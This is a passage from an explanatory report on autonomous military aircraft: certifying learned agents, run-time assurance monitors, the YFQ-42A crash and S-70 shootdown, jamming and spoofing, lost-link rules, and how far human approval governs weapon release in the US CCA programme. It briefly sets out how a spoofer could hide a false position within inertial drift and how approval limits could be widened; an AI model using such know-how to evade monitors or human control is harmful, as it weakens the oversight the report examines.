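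Certification is the formal approval that software is safe enough for its purpose. Under DO-178C, the main civil standard for aircraft software, developers are expected to trace their code back to written requirements and test it against them. This suits a program like Auto GCAS, where a requirement might be that the jet rolls upright before it pulls up, but no individual number in a neural network corresponds to a requirement. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began joint work on a standard for machine learning in aviation in 2019. Five years later, according to Colonel Valpiani of the Test Pilot School, there was still no way to certify learned agents.

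The aviation industry is starting with simpler networks. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, contributed three networks to the verification competition, all of which estimate how much longer a component will last. Ladner and colleagues explain that the company wants tools that can help such products win approval from certification authorities. The company's requirements for these networks are simple enough to write down, for example that a small error in the sensor data should not change the estimate much, but nobody has a comparable list of requirements for a good dogfighter.

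Run-time assurance would let an air force certify the monitor without certifying the agent. This may well be the quickest route to flying learned agents without a safety pilot, since *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* notes that verification methods have historically trailed new kinds of controller by years or decades. But it would shift much of the certification work to the monitor, whose sensors, aircraft model and backup manoeuvre would all need approval. The certificate would also cover only the limits that the monitor enforces, so it would not rule out an agent attacking an airliner while staying above its altitude floor and inside its geofence.

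## Two uncrewed combat aircraft lost, the S-70 and the YFQ-42A

In October 2024 Russia lost an S-70 Okhotnik, an uncrewed combat aircraft, over Ukraine, apparently because its operators could no longer control it. On 6 April 2026 an error in weight and balance figures destroyed a YFQ-42A, a much lighter uncrewed jet in the US Air Force's CCA programme. An autopilot needs those figures to be correct, and so does a monitor that keeps a jet inside its limits. Neither loss has any known connection with software that chooses tactics or targets.

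### The crash in the California desert

The YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from an airfield that its maker, General Atomics, owns near Palmdale. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) says the crash happened at about 1 p.m. and injured nobody. The Aviationist (2026) noted that it was unclear at first whether a person or software had been in control. The company had already made "push-button autonomous takeoffs and landings" with the type, according to FLYING's *GA-ASI's Uncrewed Fighter Crashes in California, Halting Testing*.

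General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the crash together. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) describes the jet as a total loss and attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers corrected the software, and the company announced on 21 May that the type was flying again. A spokesman said flights had resumed the day before, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026).

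The fault was in the flight autonomy software, or autopilot. This is separate from the mission autonomy software that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing for the programme, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). The crash therefore doesn't show how well software can fight. But mission software can only send commands to the flight software, so better mission software would not have prevented the crash.

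### How a wrong centre of gravity upsets a jet

An aircraft rotates about its centre of gravity. When a gust lifts the nose, the wings and tail produce extra lift, which acts at a point called the neutral point. This pushes the nose back down if the centre of gravity is ahead of the neutral point, but if the centre of gravity is behind it, the nose is pushed up further and the aircraft is unstable. Software can fly an unstable aircraft, as it does in the F-16, but its corrections have to suit the degree of instability.

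David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft company, described the new software as a fighter autopilot, built for snap turns, in an interview with Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Trimble calls it a "non-linear inversion autopilot". An autopilot of this type contains a mathematical model of the aircraft and works backwards from the motion it needs to the control movement that will produce it. For the nose moving up or down, the calculation is roughly

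M_c = I · a − M_air

where M_c is the turning force, or moment, that the control surfaces must supply, I is the aircraft's resistance to being rotated, a is the rotational acceleration wanted, and M_air is the moment that the air already exerts. M_air depends on the distance between the centre of gravity and the point where the lift acts. If the figure for the centre of gravity is wrong by a distance Δx, M_air is wrong by the lift multiplied by Δx.

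A hypothetical five-tonne jet in level flight has about 49,000 newtons of lift. If its pitch moment of inertia is 20,000 kilogram metres squared, a 10-centimetre error in its assumed centre of gravity produces an unwanted moment of 4,900 newton metres, which accelerates the nose by about 14 degrees per second squared. Without correction, the nose would be 7 degrees off after one second.

A jet can usually survive a small error in the centre of gravity figure because sensors detect the movement and the autopilot corrects it. The error is dangerous when the true centre of gravity is farther back than the software's figure. As the nose rises, lift increases and so does the unwanted nose-up moment, so the autopilot's corrections must grow faster than the moment does. Those corrections are weakest just after takeoff, when the aircraft is slow and has little height in which to recover. The force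 on a control surface depends on the square of the speed, so at half the speed it is a quarter as large. An error in the other direction would make the nose too heavy. General Atomics did not specify which way its figure was wrong.

An error in weight also makes the software miscalculate the jet's minimum flying speed, which rises with the square root of its weight. If a jet is 20% heavier than its software's figure, its minimum speed is about 10% higher than the software calculates. Weight and balance change during a flight as the engine burns fuel and the aircraft releases weapons. Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the YFQ-42A has since fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay at a digital target. Releasing one of these missiles, which weigh about 150 kilograms, from half a metre behind the imaginary jet's centre of gravity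 would instantly move that centre forward by about 1.5 centimetres.

Run-time assurance might not have saved the YFQ-42A, because a monitor using the same wrong figures could have miscalculated the recovery.

### What 43 flights can prove

Alexander told Trimble that the new autopilot had flown "like 43" sorties, while the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard.

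Suppose that each flight has the same probability p of failing, and that one flight's result does not affect the next. The chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After n flights without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

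The 43 clean flights therefore support only the claim that fewer than about 7% of flights would fail. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 flights would take about 300,000 clean flights, which ten test jets, each flying twice a day, would need 41 years to complete. Alexander did not claim that the old autopilot had never failed in its 700,000 sorties, but if it had not, the same rule would put its failure rate below about one in 230,000.

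However, the new autopilot's record includes a crash. If that crash is one of the 43 flights, the 95% limit rises to about 11%. Alexander gave the figure of 43 in June, after test flights had resumed, so it may also include flights with the corrected software. In that case, each version had flown fewer than 43 times.

The rule also assumes that test flights resemble later flights. A fault in calculating weight and balance might appear only with a particular combination of fuel and weapons. If only three of the 43 flights had used that combination, all without failure, the failure rate for that combination could still be as high as 63%. A test team therefore learns more from deliberately varied flights than from the same number of similar ones, even though both count equally in the total.

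### Why each update weakens the evidence

The corrected autopilot is a different program from the one that crashed, so the old version's flights are evidence about the new one only if the correction left the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Engineers can often make a good case that it did by showing that they altered one calculation and that the software still passes all its old tests. That case is much weaker for a learned agent, because retraining can change most of the numbers in the network at once. Retraining that improves how an agent evades missiles may also make it worse at something nobody thought to test again.

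Frequent software updates can keep an air force from ever gathering much evidence about any one version. A fleet of 100 jets, each flying ten times a month, makes 1,000 flights a month. If the air force replaces the software every month and restarts the count each time, it can never show from flight results alone that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Slower updates would provide more evidence about each version but leave known faults in service for longer.

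Simulation partly solves this problem. Engineers can simulate a million takeoffs of every new version, randomly varying the weight, balance, wind and sensor errors. A million runs without a crash would put the failure rate in the simulator below about three in a million. But if engineers put the same wrong weight into the autopilot and the simulator, every simulated takeoff could succeed. General Atomics did not say in its statements why its tests before the flight missed the fault.

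Staged testing, which the ACE teams used for their agents, can catch such shared mistakes. Engineers can weigh the jet, taxi it, and then fly it gently before attempting hard turns. Weighing the jet could reveal an incorrect weight that a million simulations had missed. Staged testing is good at finding faults before they cause serious damage, but it involves too few tests to establish a very low failure rate.

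Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, said the response to the crash justified accepting risk in testing "instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. This is a sensible way to test when nobody is aboard, and losing a prototype is much better than losing a squadron to the same fault in wartime. Having two competing types also kept the fault from stopping the whole programme, as an Air Force unit flew Anduril's YFQ-44A that same week.

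Helfrich's claim that the team had "pushed the envelope" is less convincing. The autopilot was new, but the jet crashed just after takeoff, a phase every later flight will include. *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force went ahead with production in June 2026 and by September had taken delivery of one of the jets, now called the FQ-42 Vengeance. The risk will therefore continue after testing, and much of the evidence about rare failures will have to come from aircraft already in service.

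### The S-70 over Kostiantynivka

The Russian loss is much harder to reconstruct. The S-70 is a stealthy flying wing of about 20 tonnes, designed to work with Russia's Su-57 fighter. On 5 October 2024, one fell near Kostiantynivka, a Ukrainian-held city in the Donetsk region. Officials in Moscow and Kyiv did not publicly explain the loss, according to BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*. A local official at first reported only that a Russian bomber had been shot down, according to ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east*.

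Videos of part of the shootdown show two aircraft flying one behind the other, then a streak of smoke leaving the rear aircraft and hitting the one in front, according to The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024). Overt Defense's *Prototype Russian S-70 Stealthy Drone Crashes In Eastern Ukraine* (2024) reports that the wreckage included a part from the fourth S-70 prototype. Photographs also showed the nose of a glide bomb, which suggests that Russia was testing the aircraft in combat, according to TWZ's *Russia's S-70 Hunter Drone Was Armed When Shot Down By Friendly Fighter* (2024).

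The rest is inference, some of it strong. Nearly everyone who has analysed the videos concludes that the rear aircraft was Russian. Many reports call it an Su-57, but Jennings points out in *Ukraine conflict* that the footage is not clear enough to confirm the type. *UK Defence Intelligence comments on Russia downing its own latest drone* (Kostina and Kizilov, 2024) reports that British defence intelligence judged it "likely" that Russia had tried to regain control and waited until the last moment before shooting. Unnamed Russian officials also spoke of a malfunction, but said it happened on a test flight.

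These accounts agree on a malfunction or loss of control, but the British published no evidence for theirs and the Russian claims are unverified. Business Insider's *Russia shot down one of its own rare combat drones* (2024) reports that Russian sources also circulated a rival theory of a bungled attack. Loss of control still seems the best explanation, because it would explain why a pilot followed a friendly drone into Ukrainian air defences and destroyed it at close range.

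The cause of the control failure is unknown. Analysts told the BBC that Ukraine might have jammed the link, but a broken part or a software fault could have had the same result.

### Jamming and false navigation signals

A jammer transmits on a receiver's frequency so that the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. A radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so if a control station is 200 kilometres from an aircraft and an equally powerful jammer is 20 kilometres away, the jamming arrives 100 times stronger than the commands. Engineers can respond with directional antennas, rapid changes of frequency, or another aircraft that relays the commands from nearby.

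Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian aviation expert, told the BBC that the Su-57 may have been relaying commands to the S-70. From one kilometre away, the fighter's signal would have been 400 times stronger than that of an equally powerful jammer at 20 kilometres. A signal that strong would make a fault aboard the drone more likely, though a jammer on the ground can be far more powerful than a fighter's radio.

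Jamming can also affect only one direction of a link. An enemy who jams the aircraft's receiver stops the operator's commands from getting through, but the operator may still receive video of the aircraft flying the wrong way.

Spoofing, the sending of false navigation signals, is harder to detect than jamming. A jammed satellite receiver usually reports that it has no position, but a spoofed one reports a wrong position as if it were correct. The aircraft can check that position against its inertial navigation, which needs no outside signal. However, inertial navigation can drift by about 1.5 kilometres in an hour, so a spoofer could hide the error within the normal drift by moving the false position less than 25 metres a minute. Encrypted military signals make spoofing much harder. There is no public evidence that anyone spoofed the S-70.

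### Returning, continuing or self-destruction

Before takeoff, an uncrewed aircraft needs instructions for what to do if it loses its control link. Its software typically starts a timer when messages stop arriving, and treats the link as lost when the timer runs out. A short timer makes the aircraft abandon missions over brief interruptions, while a long one lets it fly on without supervision. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft covers 20 kilometres in 80 seconds, about the distance from the front line to where the S-70 was shot down, according to the BBC.

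When an aircraft loses its link, returning to base is usually the safest instruction for people on the ground. The aircraft might climb to regain contact, then follow a planned route home and land by itself. But this works only if it still has accurate position data and working flight controls. It also has to pass its own side's air defences, whose crews may see an aircraft that does not answer, as the Patriot crew did with the British Tornado in 2003. And if every aircraft turns back when it loses its link, an enemy can defeat a whole formation with jammers.

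Continuing the mission removes that incentive to jam, but the operator can no longer change the plan or call off an attack. Designers can separate flying from firing, so that an aircraft without a link continues along its route but keeps its weapons locked. This suits reconnaissance well, but it still lets an enemy prevent an attack by jamming the link.

Operators can destroy an uncrewed aircraft when it can neither return nor safely continue. Self-destruct devices exist, but air forces more often have a fighter ready to shoot down a stray drone, and the United States has done this several times, according to TWZ's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024). A fighter pilot can wait, look at the aircraft and check whether control has returned, whereas a faulty self-destruct device might blow up a working jet. But the pilot has to follow the drone, which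 over Kostiantynivka exposed a crewed fighter to Ukrainian missiles, a danger that uncrewed aircraft are supposed to spare pilots.

The wreckage of the S-70 set a house on fire, and Ukrainian forces still recovered large pieces of the aircraft despite the shootdown. Ukraine's military intelligence service later listed 30 foreign-made components from the wreck, according to TWZ's *Russia's S-70 Hunter Flying Wing Drone Downed In Ukraine*.

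## Who decides to fire in the US Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme

The YFQ-42A is one of two aircraft in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. A crash in April 2026 grounded the type for about six weeks but did little to slow the programme. The Air Force ordered both aircraft into production in June and had fired a missile from each by the end of November. It says that a human operator will always decide when the aircraft fire, but it has revealed much less about how the operator makes that decision, or how much of it the software has already determined.

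### Two aircraft and a choice of software

General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A, and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A. Both are jets without cockpits that will mainly be used for air-to-air combat alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. The YFQ-42A carries its missiles in an internal bay, while the YFQ-44A carries them under its wings.

The production contracts of 17 June cover at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The Air Force keeps the price secret but says it has met its goal of a third of the cost of an F-35, or roughly $30 million or less per aircraft by the magazine's estimate. The Air Force has since said it wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 eventually, Stassis reports. If it has only a little over 150 at the end of 2030, it will need almost 350 more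 in about two years.

The aircraft makers supply the flight autonomy, but the Air Force buys the mission autonomy separately. Taylor's (2026) *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* reports that Shield AI's mission software, Hivemind, first flew on the YFQ-44A in February 2026. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick flew the YFQ-42A on its first semi-autonomous mission, according to UAS Vision's *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone with Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*. Either company could still be replaced. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes a pool of six suppliers, three of which (Anduril, Collins and Shield AI) won money for the first of two six-month contests. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

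Suppliers can compete like this because both aircraft use the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for how mission software exchanges orders and data with an aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* claims that engineers can move mission software from one aircraft type to another in hours rather than months. The standard also separates mission software from the systems that keep the aircraft flying safely. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* says this lets engineers update the mission software quickly "without impacting airworthiness".

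That is a sensible design, and it limits the damage a bad update could do to the flying. But an update that doesn't affect airworthiness can still change which contacts the software classifies as hostile, or how it describes them to the pilot. Where engineers put the check for human approval therefore matters a good deal. If the check is part of the mission software, they have to test it again after every update and every change of supplier. If it is a small, separate program in the aircraft that blocks any weapon launch without a valid approval, they can test it once and leave it alone. Such a program would be a fairly simple form of run-time assurance.

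The way the Air Force pays for the software could also affect approvals. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs, and the amount depends partly on their feedback and on how the software performs in combat. Busy pilots may well prefer software that prompts them less often, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to make approval as quick as possible.

### From inert missiles to flying in formation

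In February 2026 the YFQ-44A began flying with training versions of the AIM-120 that could not be launched from the wing. The YFQ-42A was to follow, with missiles in its bay, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*. These flights tested only how the airframe handled the extra weight and drag. Nobody ordered a shot, and the software had no target to choose. In later tests, engineers checked the data link between aircraft and missile and made sure that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely, though only in a simulated environment.

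The first real shot, which the Air Force announced on 15 July, came from a YFQ-44A over the Mojave Desert. The target was "digital", meaning it existed only as data. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes a statement from Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president. He said that the jet took off from Edwards Air Force Base, Anduril's Lattice software "ingested a target track", an operator told the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired "as instructed".

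On this account, the operator chose the target. The word "ingested" suggests that the track came from outside the aircraft, in which case the software did not have to find or identify the target. The software may have chosen the route to the firing position and the moment of launch, but Shushnar does not say so. He calls the shot "beyond-line-of-sight" but does not say whether the operator or the target was out of sight. If he meant the operator, the order must have travelled through a satellite or another relay. Neither Anduril nor the Air Force has said what the operator saw, how long after the order the aircraft fired, or whether the operator could have cancelled the shot.

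General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said the missile "was tracking the target", according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). The target was digital and reflected no radar waves, so the missile was presumably following position updates over its data link. A spokesperson said the missile was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), but The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) points to coloured bands on it that normally indicate an explosive warhead and fuel. Either way, the test was good evidence that the aircraft can launch a missile on command, but it showed little about earlier steps in the kill chain.

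In October the pilot of an F-22 directed a YFQ-44A from the air using what the Air Force called "high-level directives". The software decided how to carry them out, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. It was making tactical choices, probably including which way to turn and where to position the aircraft. The Air Force has not published the directives. "Patrol this area" and "attack the aircraft to the north" are both high-level, but the second is much closer to an order to fire. The Air Force has also not disclosed whether the pilot had to approve each simulated shot.

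On 26 October several CCAs flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI announced the flight in November, and Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported it on the 10th. The company said that Hivemind had flown both this test and the F-22 one, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. When several aircraft fight together, a person or software has to decide which aircraft takes which opponent. If Hivemind decided this, it did part of the "target" step. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* notes that the company did not specify the number or types of aircraft. The published accounts also do not explain what a person ordered or approved.

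In November, the YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal bay at another digital target. General Atomics declined to comment on the lessons of the test, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

In the two shots, a person gave a clear order and there was no search for a target. The October flights used more tactical software but involved no missile. No announced test has had software find and propose a target, a person approve the attack, and the aircraft then fire a real missile.

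### Reading the July statement

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* contains two statements that seem to contradict each other. It says that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, as saying the tests confirmed that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

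Both can be true if "employ" in the first sentence refers to the decision to attack and "sequence" in the second refers to the steps that follow. After a person has ordered an attack on a particular aircraft, the jet still has to fly into range, pass the target's position to the missile, open the bay doors if it has them, launch the missile, and send it updates. Software can do all of that without making the decision to attack. UK Defence Journal's *US Air Force drone fires AIM-120 in live test* reads the statement this way, with a human setting the parameters and authorising the attack and the aircraft carrying out parts of what follows. Shushnar's account of the July shot also fits this reading.

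The "parameters" could be narrow or very broad. A pilot might define them as one track and the next 30 seconds, or as a block of sky, a 20-minute period and any aircraft that the software rates as hostile. In the second case the software picks the target, but an official could still say that a human decided to release the weapon, because a human set the limits. Under the common definition, that aircraft would nevertheless be an autonomous weapon system.

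The Air Force constantly uses the word "semi-autonomous", but the word does not specify who decides to fire. Military Times' *US Air Force eyes autonomous Northrop Grumman drone for CCA program* (2026) says it means that the aircraft "can fly and attack on their own with minimal direction from nearby pilots". This journalist's interpretation is hard to reconcile with a human deciding on every weapon release, but the word itself does not rule that interpretation out.

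The promise has also changed since February, when the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* said that a human keeps authority over weapons release "throughout development and testing". Read strictly, that wording doesn't cover war. The July statement drops the restriction and calls human oversight a "foundational principle" of the programme, which is a considerably stronger commitment. It also says that the operator controls the aircraft "at all times". That can't be literally true of an aircraft that has lost its link to the operator, so it must describe either normal conditions or an intention.

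### What an approval covers

Whether an approval is a real decision depends first on what the operator sees. If the display shows only a symbol labelled "hostile", the operator can agree or disagree with the software but cannot check its judgement. The operator could check it if the display also showed the evidence behind the label, such as the missing transponder reply, the type of radar the contact is using and how sure the software is of each. Ideally, some of that evidence would come from a source other than the aircraft proposing the shot, giving the operator the independent check that the Patriot crew lacked when they shot down the Tornado.

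The approval's scope and duration matter just as much and are easier to compare. The three approvals below are invented, but each would fit the phrase "pilot-defined parameters".

| Approval | Who picks the aircraft to attack | How far a contact flies in that time at 250 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| One missile at this track, within 30 seconds | The pilot | 7.5 kilometres |
| One missile at either aircraft in this pair, within two minutes | The pilot picks the pair and the software picks the aircraft | 30 kilometres |
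| Any aircraft the software rates as hostile in this area, within 20 minutes | The software | 300 kilometres |

With the first approval, the situation at launch is usually close to the one the pilot judged. With the third, the software may attack an aircraft that was not on the display when the pilot gave permission. The pilot has approved a method of choosing targets, and the result depends on how accurately the software classifies them.

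Pilots have more control over the decision to fire if they can withdraw their approval. This is easy before launch, provided that the link works and the aircraft carries out the command. It is much harder after launch, because an AIM-120 can keep searching with its own radar even if the aircraft stops sending it updates.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose an F-22 pilot is leading two armed CCAs, which fly some distance ahead. An unknown aircraft approaches one of the CCAs head-on, closing at 500 metres per second. The CCA can fire its AIM-120 missile once the aircraft is within 32 kilometres, as the Air Force lists the missile's range as at least that far. These numbers are illustrative because the real ones are secret.

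The CCA's sensors find the contact at 80 kilometres, which leaves 96 seconds before it is in range. The software spends 20 seconds fixing the contact. It sends a transponder query and gets no reply, compares the contact's radar emissions with a library, and rates it as an enemy fighter with 90% confidence. It keeps tracking the contact and passes the track to the F-22.

Thirty seconds after detection, with the contact at 65 kilometres, the software moves to the "target" step and proposes that the nearer CCA fire one missile. The pilot has 66 seconds to respond, but he is busy with his own jet and does not look at the request for the first 40. He then reads it for ten seconds and approves it, with the contact now at 40 kilometres. His approval covers only that track and lasts 30 seconds.

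The software then has 16 seconds to manoeuvre and prepare the missile. At 32 kilometres it checks that the approval is still valid, and it fires. If the missile averages 900 metres per second and the contact keeps approaching at 250, they meet about 28 seconds later. The software looks for signs of a hit, such as a track that breaks up or disappears, and reports the result.

The pilot made the decision to fire with a working link and a narrow approval, but he spent only ten of the 96 seconds deciding. By then the software had found and classified the contact, selected the weapon and chosen which CCA would shoot. He could have rejected the proposal, but he could hardly have identified the contact himself in ten seconds.

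A lot can also change in the 16 seconds between approval and launch. If the contact turns away, the pilot may no longer have a reason to attack it, but the approval still stands unless the designers made it lapse when the contact changes course. If a second aircraft crosses the contact's path, the software may confuse the two tracks, in an error like the one suspected aboard the USS Vincennes, and attach the approval to the wrong aircraft.

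An enemy might also jam the link five seconds after the approval. The approval remains valid for another 25 seconds, and the CCA reaches firing range in 11. If its rules require only a valid approval, it fires, and the pilot cannot call it off. If they also require a working link at the moment of launch, it holds its fire, and the enemy learns that jamming protects his aircraft. The first rule seems defensible when the approval is this short and specific. With the 20-minute approval, it would let a jet that nobody can reach keep choosing targets until the approval expires.

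### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

A pilot flying a fighter cannot also fly a second jet by hand. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* notes that the pilot already has to fly, manage sensors, assess threats and decide on weapons. This is the main argument for mission autonomy, which lets the pilot direct other aircraft with short orders instead of flying them remotely.

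The public tests involve very few aircraft. In the October flight, the F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. In a US Navy test in December 2025, a virtual F/A-18 ordered two target drones flown by Hivemind to defend patrol areas against two simulated opponents, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*.

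The accounts of these tests give no figures for the pilots' workload or mistakes. Shield AI (2026) claimed in a June announcement that its software for groups of aircraft would reduce the operator's workload, but gave no measurements either. The tests show that one or two aircraft can receive a fighter's orders and act on them, but how well a pilot would judge the aircraft's proposals in a fight is not publicly known.

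In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to direct an MQ-20, a General Atomics drone that stands in for future combat aircraft. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a company vice president admitted it is very hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. A second test, in February 2026, used a different interface. TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft* had earlier reported that the Air Force wanted to fit tablet-based controls to its F-22s.

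The number of aircraft matters because a pilot's attention is limited. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that each CCA needs ten seconds of attention every minute. A pilot with nothing else to do could then direct six, but one who needs half his attention for his own jet could direct only three.

That assumes the requests arrive evenly spaced, but in combat they would tend to come together. Suppose four CCAs meet an enemy formation and all request permission to fire when the pilot has 26 seconds left. He can spend ten seconds on each of two requests and let the others lapse, which loses two good shots if the software was right. Or he can spend six and a half seconds on each, much of which he will need to work out which contact is which. He could also approve all four at once, which solves the time problem but is a broader approval of the kind in the lower rows of the table. An air force that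 wants each pilot to direct more aircraft therefore has to accept hastier approvals or broader ones, unless the software and displays become good enough to make each judgement easier.

The Air Force could run simulator tests that plant mistakes in the software's proposals, such as an airliner labelled as a bomber, and count how many the pilots approve when directing one aircraft, then two, then four. The tests would need many planted mistakes, because even if pilots caught all of 30, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10% (the 95% confidence limit given by the rule of three).

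### Pressure on the approval rule

The programme's supporters have a good argument for this division of work. Software reacts faster than a person and can handle tedious flying, while the pilot knows the mission, the orders and the wider situation. Air Force officials say crews will use a CCA's weapons as they would a crewed aircraft's, under the same commanders and law. A fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range already relies on software that turns radar echoes into symbols. Approving a shot from a CCA 30 kilometres ahead is a modest further step, and it keeps the pilot farther from the enemy's missiles. With no crew aboard, the aircraft can also be put at risk while waiting for better identification.

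The comparison works best for a pilot with one CCA and time to think. It is weaker when the pilot is directing four and sees their targets only as the software presents them. The CCA programme could develop the habit that John Hawley found in missile defence, where officials counted a person sitting at the console as human control. If the software is right 99 times out of 100, a pilot who has approved 50 good proposals in training will tend to approve the next one without much thought, which is automation bias. It would still be accurate to say that a human decides on every release, but the human would add very little to the decision.

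Training can reduce this, especially if it includes proposals that the pilot should reject. Using the same software in training as in war would help pilots learn its weaknesses, but the Air Force's plans for frequent updates make this harder. UA.News reports that Shield AI hopes the service will eventually be able to fly a sortie, change the software overnight and fly again the next day. A pilot could then be supervising software that makes different mistakes from the ones he learned to spot a week earlier.

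Losing the link also creates a reason to loosen the rule. The Air Force is buying these aircraft to fight in what it calls contested environments, where a capable enemy will try to jam them. If a CCA may fire only with fresh approval, jamming stops it from firing just when the crewed fighters need its missiles. A commander who is losing aircraft would have a strong motive to ask for broader approvals in advance. Granting them might not require a new aircraft or even new software. If the aircraft already fires "within pilot-defined parameters", someone could widen those parameters from 30 seconds to 20 minutes and from one track to an area. The limit would then depend on Pentagon policy and the orders of the day, both of which can change faster than the design of a jet.

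The pressure may be manageable. An enemy would find it harder to cut a CCA's link to a pilot flying nearby than its link to a distant ground station. A CCA that has lost its link can still serve as a decoy, jammer or scout, or fly home with its missiles. Commanders may also not want armed jets they cannot contact flying near their own pilots, because people and machines have often mistaken friendly aircraft for enemies.

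But these arguments depend on how the aircraft behave when communications fail, and the Air Force has published little about that. Tom's Hardware lists electronic interference, interrupted communications and weapons authorisation among the things the Air Force still has to test. Both aircraft types were due to take part in Emerald Flag, an exercise in December 2026, but the Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would not discuss the plans beforehand and would provide only "limited details" afterwards.

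## AI-piloted and uncrewed fighters in Türkiye, Australia, Europe and China

Türkiye and Australia each shot down a target drone with a missile from an uncrewed jet in late 2025, more than seven months before the US Air Force announced its first missile shot from a CCA. In Sweden, an AI agent had already flown a production fighter in practice combat beyond visual range. China has paraded several types of uncrewed jet but has published much less about what they can do. These programmes partly test the common prediction that competition between air forces will lead them to remove people from the decision to fire.

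### Kızılelma

Baykar, the Turkish maker of the TB2 armed drone, builds Kızılelma, an uncrewed jet that weighs up to 8.5 tonnes at takeoff and can reach 90% of the speed of sound. According to Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025), Kızılelma detected and tracked a jet-powered target drone with its own radar on 29 November 2025, then hit it with a Gökdoğan, a Turkish beyond-visual-range missile. The test took place off Sinop, on the Black Sea coast, and the head of the Turkish air force watched from one of the F-16s flying alongside. TWZ's *Turkey's Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* dates the test to 28 November, but Yaylali's *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile* also gives the 29th.

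The test covered more of the kill chain than the American shots of 2026, which used simulated targets. Kızılelma had to find a real aircraft with its own radar and hit it. It did not have to determine whether the aircraft was hostile, because the test team had launched it as a target.

Baykar writes that Kızılelma "fired" the missile but does not disclose whether a person gave the order or the software acted alone. A ground operator probably gave it, judging by Baykar's earlier armed drones, which have crews on the ground. An American Predator drone fired a missile at an Iraqi fighter in December 2002, so the company is wrong to claim that no other uncrewed aircraft had fired at an airborne target before. The Predator's missile missed, and the Iraqi pilot shot the drone down.

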